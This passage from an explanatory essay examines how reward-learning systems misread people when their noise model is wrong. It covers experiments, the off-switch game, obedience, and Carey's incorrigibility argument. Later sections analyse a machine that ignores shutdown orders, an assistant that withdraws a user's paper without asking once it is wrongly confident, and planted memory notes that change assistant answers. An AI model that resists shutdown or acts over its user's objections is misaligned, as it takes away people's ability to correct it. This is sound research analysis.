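| Network trained to assume Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model, but Shah and colleagues conclude that using a neural network instead of an exact planner loses much more than this gains. That is true for people without noise, for whom the exact planner earned about nine points more than either algorithm. The exact planner did far worse with noisy people, but it assumed the wrong noise level, and Shah and colleagues didn't test an exact planner with the right one.

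Algorithm 2 depended heavily on its initial training on optimal behaviour. Without it, planning with the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, this version predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, against 63.6% for the full algorithm. Someone choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version with the worse rewards.

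These conditions were favourable because the learner had thousands of demonstrations from simulated people who never changed how they planned. Shah and colleagues say that real people probably have different biases on different tasks. An engineer who knows the type of bias can build it into the model directly, and the bias may even help reveal the reward. In Chan and colleagues' ice grid, an optimist risks passing a hole to reach the larger of two rewards and so reveals which is larger, while a rational person avoids the hole whichever is larger.

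### A low noise level as a warning

A less ambitious goal is for the learner to detect when none of its explanations fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tests this with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The robot's reward model includes three features of a path: how efficient it is, how close it stays to the table and how close it comes to a laptop. The robot infers the weights on these features together with β.

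Boltzmann choices depend only on β times the weights, so the robot fixes the length of the weight vector at 1. The fitted β then measures how well the best combination of known features accounts for the person's behaviour. Maximum likelihood matches the model's average features to the person's, so the fitted β is zero exactly when the person's average features equal those of random choices.

This check would have helped in the earlier example, where a commuter took the fastest of three trains most often but the learner inferred that the commuter disliked saving time. The fitted β would have been only about 0.02 per minute, low enough to suggest that minutes saved explained almost nothing about the commuter's choices. After such a warning, a robot could ask for clarification, or ignore the input and keep its prior beliefs.

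Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide the arm from a shelf to a table. When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to infer the right feature with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model, none of the features in the model explained the demonstrations well, and the robot inferred a low β, as intended.

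The warning failed when the participants started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from one of these paths that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop, so combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

The robot also raised something close to a false alarm about a feature it knew, the cup's closeness to the table. It measured closeness by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path dropped to the table at once. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot treated their motions as noisy. One demonstration could leave it unsure, but it identified the feature from all 12 together.

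In another study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. The robot estimated β by comparing the force a person used with the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower can push straight down. Twisting the cup upright may also lower it, but with more force than lowering it requires, so the robot infers a low β and hardly changes its beliefs about height.

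When the correction concerned a feature the robot didn't know, this method kept the arm closer to the desired path than a fixed β did (p = 0.001). It stopped the robot from learning something false, but it didn't identify what the person wanted. When the robot knew the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.005) but didn't feel that the robot understood them better (p = 0.46).

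A more basic limitation is that a low β indicates inconsistent choices, but people can also make the same mistake consistently. The shopper who never notices the cheaper peanuts buys the flashy pack every time, and the short-sighted person on the ice always heads for the nearer reward. A learner would fit a high β to both and assign high probability to the wrong reward.

### When a false model fits perfectly

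If rewards are unrestricted, the learner may find no misfit even when its model of people is wrong, because the Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. For example, a penalty of −13.5 perfectly explained the choices of the commuter who overestimated the chance of missing a connection. Estimating β doesn't reveal the error either, since rescaling the reward can compensate for any value of β.

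*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this problem behavioural misspecification and distinguishes it from statistical misspecification, in which the functions available to the learner can't represent the quantities it is estimating. When the misspecification is purely behavioural, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the person's actual reward.

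A learner can detect a false model when the model has fewer free parameters than there are measurements to fit. In the earlier example of annotators who sometimes picked at random, no values of the two score gaps could fit all three comparison percentages, so the model had to be wrong somewhere. But the discrepancy is small, so a standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would need about 1,600 comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

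Even then, the test wouldn't identify the cause. Occasional random choices, normally distributed errors or a mixture of annotators with different values could all produce a misfit. Bobu and colleagues interpret a low β as a sign of a missing feature, but a clumsy person who cares only about known features could also produce a low β.

A behavioural dataset may also leave out observations that the decision-maker saw. A doctor who notices that a patient looks worse, for instance, may choose a treatment that seems odd from the recorded measurements. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) estimate how much information could be missing. They tested their algorithm on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive-care records. The simulations are the better check on its accuracy, because real medical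 records don't show which observations are missing.

### Reporting a range of conclusions

If the data can't show which noise model is right, a researcher can report how much the conclusion depends on the model assumed. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2023) develops a way to do this for economic models of choice. These models usually add a random term to the value a person places on each option. The person knows this term, but the researcher can't see it and usually assumes that it follows the Gumbel distribution, which leads to the Boltzmann formula. A reward learner's noise model treats the random term as an error of judgement instead, but the choice probabilities are the same.

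Christensen and Connault consider every distribution of the random part within a distance δ of the assumed one. For each, they keep only the model parameters that still reproduce the observed choices. They then report the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest, such as how much people would gain from a subsidy. There are infinitely many distributions to search, but they prove that the search reduces to a convex problem with finitely many unknowns.

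When the random part of a choice is an error, the inferred reward can depend on how those errors are assumed to be distributed. For the commuter who takes the connecting train on 77% of mornings, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 implies that this train is better by 1.2 points. If the errors in comparing the trains keep the same mean and variance but can follow any distribution, the train's true advantage can be anything from about −1 to 3.3 points. At the lower end, the commuter slightly overrates the connecting train on 77% of mornings and greatly underrates it on the rest, so they usually take the worse train. If the errors must also be symmetric, the advantage is between 0 and 2.7 points, which is enough to tell which train the commuter prefers but not by how much.

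Christensen and Connault applied the method to John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. Rust's model is used to infer the cost of a new engine and the cost of maintaining an old one from replacement decisions at different mileages. Each row below, taken from their 2021 preprint, shows one end of the range for the welfare gain from a 10% cut in maintenance costs, with the corresponding inferred costs.

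| Distribution of the random part | Welfare gain | Replacement cost | Maintenance cost | Ratio of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | about 73 | 10.2 | 2.29 | 4.4 |
| Within δ = 0.01, lowest gain | 44.6 | 7.3 | 1.40 | 5.2 |
| Within δ = 0.01, highest gain | 105.4 | 13.4 | 3.31 | 4.1 |

The distributions in the last two rows look almost identical to the Gumbel case when plotted, yet the highest welfare gain is more than twice the lowest. This is less of a problem for a reward learner, because the two costs rise and fall together, which mostly rescales the reward, and the ranking of replacement policies depends only on the ratio between them. That ratio changes much less than the welfare gain. With δ = 10, however, the ratios at the two ends are 36 and 3.3, so the ranking of policies is also uncertain.

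Christensen and Connault also re-examined a finding about how much a college degree benefits women in the marriage market. Under the Gumbel assumption, the gain over having only some college rose from negative to positive across generations of white American women. When they allowed distributions within δ = 0.01 of the Gumbel, the sign of the gain became uncertain in every generation. Adding a symmetry restriction on the distribution shrank the ranges of possible gains by about two thirds, and the increase across generations reappeared.

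The analyst chooses the size of δ by judgement. Economists sometimes consider only tiny departures, arguing that a statistical test would catch larger ones. Christensen and Connault reject this argument for their models, because different distributions of the random part can fit the same choices equally well. Their method keeps the rest of the model fixed. In the bus example, it assumes that the random part doesn't depend on mileage, that the operator plans optimally and that the discount rate is right. The reported range therefore doesn't cover someone who overlooks options or discounts hyperbolically.

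### Fewer rewards and more kinds of evidence

Restricting the rewards a learner considers can limit the damage, as in the theorems that require preferences to have a minimum and maximum strength. It can also reveal a false human model, because fewer rewards can explain away the model's mistakes. But if the restriction is itself wrong, the learner may settle on the nearest available reward, as the robot did when it inferred that a person was concerned about a laptop rather than a person's body. Bobu and colleagues also note that the more rewards a robot considers, the more easily it can explain any single input, so it takes many varied inputs to reveal that no reward explains them all.

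Sometimes a machine can do without a noise model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* mentions a method by Syed and Schapire (2007) that treats learning from a demonstrator as a game. The machine chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent chooses the reward from an allowed set. Suppose a commuter's journeys average 40 minutes and one change, and the machine finds a policy that averages 35 minutes and 0.8 changes. If the commuter dislikes both time and changes, and cares about nothing else, the new policy is better for them whatever weight they give to each. The machine doesn't need to know why the commuter took the slower routes, but it must know which features matter and in which direction. When a faster route needs more changes, the machine also needs to know the weights.

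Watching the person in a second environment can expose a false model that fitted perfectly in the first. Suppose the commuter who overestimated the risk of a missed connection has now missed one. They can wait, with a penalty of 6 points, or take a taxi, with a penalty of 8. Their mistaken belief no longer matters, so with β = 1 they wait 88% of the time. The learner has inferred a penalty of 13.5 points for waiting, so it predicts that they will wait only 0.4% of the time. A few such choices would show that no single penalty explains both decisions, but they wouldn't show whether a false belief or a dislike of risk is responsible. The guarantee for imperfect experts in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires one reward to explain the person's behaviour in every environment, so it wouldn't apply to this commuter.

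Observing different environments also helps with ordinary ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, the inferred reward will work in a new environment even if the data don't fully identify it. But observing more environments doesn't correct the predictions of a mistaken human model.

Similarly, a learner can compare different types of feedback. A person who plans only a few steps ahead may demonstrate a poor route but recognise the better of two finished routes, since comparing them requires no planning. A conflict between the demonstration and the comparison would suggest a planning bias. However, people may make more random errors in one type of feedback than in the other, and a learner that ignores this may mistake those errors for a conflict. Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating the noise level separately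 for each type. If the person overlooks the same options in both types, both will support the same wrong reward, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation passes all of these checks. A commuter who wanted long, expensive journeys and was reliably bad at getting them would also wait for the next train instead of taking the taxi, and pick the faster of two finished routes. A learner can reject that explanation only by assuming, as Shah and colleagues' second algorithm does, that people are reasonably good at getting what they want.

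## How far can a machine that acts on inferred rewards be trusted?

A machine can copy someone well while being wrong about why they act. The commuter who thinks the connection fails half the time takes the connecting train on 46% of mornings and averages about −3.4 points a journey. A machine that copies those choices averages the same, even if it has inferred a penalty of −13.5 for a missed connection instead of the true −6. If it instead uses that penalty to choose a route, it takes the direct train every morning and averages −4, which is worse than copying the commuter and further from the best possible average of −2.8.

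The same penalty does more harm in a new situation. Once the commuter is stranded at the junction, the machine calls a taxi, which loses 8 points, to avoid a wait that would lose 6. Hong and colleagues point out that people infer rewards instead of copying behaviour because they don't know in advance where the machine will have to act. Some environments greatly amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards, so no bound on the machine's performance can hold for every environment. Their theorem therefore bounds the error in the reward's parameters, and even this favourable result doesn't guarantee how well a machine will do somewhere new.

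### Doing better than people

In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem". A learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

Christiano points out that a machine that chooses actions by perfectly predicting a person's behaviour does exactly what that person would do. To do better, it has to discard some of the behaviour as mistakes, and only the noise model determines which parts to discard. He therefore calls this model "the main affair". Armstrong and Mindermann later showed that predictive accuracy can't identify the right one.

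Random mistakes are easy to handle, because a rough noise model is enough to find the best action as long as people choose it most often. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company, and he expects describing human imperfections to be about as hard as modelling human behaviour completely.

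### When waiting looks like not caring

Steinhardt and Evans made a related argument in a 2017 essay, with examples of ordinary behavior that a learner misreads because its model of humans is false. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the learner infers that they like resetting it. In a third example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks correctly predicts 99% of their days, so it can predict their behavior better than a theory that has the right goal but makes small errors about how they pursue it. But if a shortcut to the goal appears, the first theory wrongly predicts that they will carry on with the boring task.

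Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. A rational person who wanted to finish it would start on the first day, since waiting gains nothing. Steinhardt and Evans ran a learner that assumed optimal choice with an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that Alice didn't care about the paper. When she finished it on day nine, the learner's estimate of how much she cared only returned to roughly its starting point, because it now attributed all her behavior to noise. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that she didn't care.

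In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose the learner expects someone who cares about a paper to put off work on 40% of days, and someone who doesn't care to put it off on 80%. Each day Alice puts off work doubles the learner's odds that she doesn't care. If the odds start even, they reach 64 to 1 after six days of delay.

More varied data would help with the café and the boring task, but not with Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, but Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant still shouldn't offer him cigarettes. People reject that theory because they know something about addiction, but that knowledge is hard to turn into a formal assumption. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) leaves a similar case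 open. If someone smokes only because they falsely believe it is harmless, should a machine help them get what they want or what they would want if they knew the facts?

### Why an uncertain machine would let people stop it

If a machine may be wrong about what people want, it matters whether they can correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the reward can give a machine a reason to allow correction. In the game, the machine doesn't know U, the value of its plan to a person. It can act at once and earn U, switch itself off and earn 0, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. If the person allows the plan exactly when U is positive, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the machine earns U when U is positive and 0 otherwise.

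Suppose Alice's assistant might withdraw her paper from a conference. If it does, she gains 10 points from the work saved if she doesn't care about the paper, but loses 20 if she does. After two days of waiting, the learner above puts the probability that she cares at 20%, so withdrawing the paper at once has an estimated value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. First asking someone who always answers correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, because the assistant then withdraws the paper only if she doesn't care about it.

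People sometimes answer wrongly. If Alice does so with probability e, asking is worth

8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e,

which is more than 4 only if e is below a third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

For a Boltzmann person and a machine whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, they prove that the advantage of waiting over the machine's next best option is

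σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the machine's belief, π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the machine's expected gain from the person's knowledge, which disappears as the machine becomes certain. The second is its expected loss if the person were to overrule it at random.

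### Growing certain of the wrong thing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to later work, but those effects are easy to calculate in Alice's case. She cares about the paper throughout, yet each day she waits, the machine assigns a higher probability to her not caring.

| Days Alice has waited | Inferred probability that she cares | Asking is worthwhile if her error rate is below |
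|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 11% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Suppose the machine assumes that Alice answers wrongly 5% of the time. On day four it would ask before withdrawing the paper. On day six it withdraws the paper without asking, because even after a "no" it would put the probability that she cares at 23% and still expect withdrawing to be worth about 3 points. The extra data has made the machine so certain that it has no reason to ask Alice, though it is no more accurate than before.

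Adding artificial uncertainty would keep the machine asking but make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine created the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from. They also note that a machine with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that deference then depends on where the machine can get information as well as on how accurate its confidence is.

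### When should a robot disobey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a stream of orders and infers its owner's reward from them. If its model is right, the robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and strictly better if the owner ever makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the owner. A more error-prone owner eventually gains more from the robot's disobedience, but the robot takes longer to learn what that owner wants.

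Giving the robot a false model of its owner's noise level could change its actions if it was Bayesian with an informative prior, but not if it used maximum likelihood.

Leaving features out of the robot's reward model was a more serious error. In simulations with ten possible actions and a reward that depended on ten features, a robot whose model included too few of them obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Suppose three trains take 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and a passenger orders the 40-minute one because it has free seats. If the robot's model includes only journey time, any nonzero weight on it makes either the fastest or the slowest train best, so the robot always overrules the order. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

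Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few. But their simulated owners were Boltzmann-rational, and the advice is riskier when people have systematic biases, because a flexible reward model can fit a bias as if it were a preference, as happened with the −13.5 penalty.

They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it infers. For each order, it checks whether a reward fitted to that order alone would have led it to obey. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always pass, so one that often fails is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. The robot with the three trains would fail whenever the passenger ordered the 40-minute one. In the simulations, the test improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not worsen that of the others.

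### One wrong sign

Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that these arguments for deference fail just when people most need an off switch. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is.

In Carey's counterexample, a machine can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the plan is worth either 2 or −50. One time in ten, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus, and the machine calculates that the plan is worth 2 or 54.

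The person can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the machine has started the plan. A machine with the error ignores the order. Under its formula, continuing is best whatever θ is, so it treats the order as a random slip and learns nothing about θ from it. In 5% of cases the error is present and θ is 1, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the expected result. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the person would be better off without the machine.

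If the programmers instead force the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the machine starts the risky plan. The result is then 1 nine times out of ten and 0 the other time, an average of 0.9. But if a faulty machine can reach its goal without passing through a state where the off switch works, it will, and the expected result is negative again.

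The error Carey studies is in the formula for the reward, not in the noise model, but he argues that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause the same failure. He also shows that a robot can pass the test proposed by Milli and colleagues and still be dangerous. For example, an express and a stopping train might leave from the same platform, and the robot might record both as "the platform 2 train". If its owner always orders the express, the robot predicts every order correctly, but when it takes over, it could put the owner on the stopping train every day.

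The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues are right that an obedient machine can't correct its owner's mistakes. But their guarantee assumes that the machine has the right beliefs about the reward, given the evidence, and people want an off switch partly in case it doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows everything the person has observed. Both are hard to guarantee outside a simulation.

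Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to build such incentives directly and proves that a small set of specified reward functions is enough to make a machine accept correction in a more general version of the off-switch game. With this approach, the machine's deference doesn't depend entirely on what it has inferred about people.

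### Better models or more caution?

Hong and colleagues see their results as a reason to keep improving human models, since better models led to better inferred rewards in their experiments.

The strongest reply is that researchers can't measure the model error in Hong and colleagues' guarantee without knowing the person's true reward. They can only measure how well the model fits the person's behavior under the inferred reward. For the commuter with the false belief, that fit is perfect, but the divergence at the true reward is 0.22. Researchers who judged the model by its fit would think it needed no improvement. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when its assumptions fail could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

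Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and examine learned rewards before relying on them. They also suggest combining behaviour with other kinds of data and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward.

Their critics can reply that a model fails their test if it goes wrong for even one possible reward, so failing is weak evidence of how often it would go wrong in practice. The alternatives are also fallible. An engineer who examines a learned reward would notice a landing pad in the wrong place, but a penalty of −13.5 for missing a connection looks like an ordinary dislike of waiting. Asking people what they want isn't a reliable substitute either. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The choices of people who showed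 more biases were harder to predict from their past choices and especially from their instructions. The experiment measured how well the agents predicted people's choices, so an agent that reproduced someone's bias would have scored well.

Developers can improve human models and examine the results. It is harder to decide what a machine should do while its human model is good but unproven. Milli and colleagues recommend that it err on the side of obedience, even though they expect a well-informed machine to do better by sometimes disobeying. This seems right where mistakes are hard to undo, because obeying loses at most the value the machine could have added, while a wrongly confident machine can do much worse than the person would have done alone.

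### Assistants that act on inferred preferences

Developers are already building assistants that act on preferences their users haven't stated. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes one for personal devices that estimates how a user weighs five kinds of preference and decides whether to help without being asked. The paper acknowledges that errors in these estimates can make its help intrusive or badly timed.

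*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) argues that a fixed set of learned values is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, but not for an autonomous system that changes the world around it. Spizzirri proposes revising the machine's values through continued interaction. Alice's learner shows that revision alone isn't enough, since it updated its beliefs every day and became more wrong each time until she did the work.

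Another approach is to help people work out what they want before a machine acts. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people often form preferences by reflecting on a new situation, so there may be no finished preference for a learner to find. Its system uses a language model to guide that reflection. Steinhardt and Evans had mentioned choices made after careful thought as better evidence of values, but warned that the idea would be hard to turn into a safe algorithm.

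*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests assistants against a simpler rule, that they shouldn't silently assume things about users or decide for them. Assistants often store notes about a user's preferences, and a malicious document can plant a false one. When the notes were neutral, two of the models tested always mentioned the trade-off if they picked an option in a value-laden choice. After the researchers planted a preference, these two models picked an option without mentioning the trade-off in 80–95% of answers.

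That rule would have helped Alice. If her assistant had told her it was about to withdraw the paper because she didn't seem to care about it, she could have objected. But her objection would have saved the paper only if the assistant had to obey it, because the assistant would have calculated that her "no" was probably a mistake.
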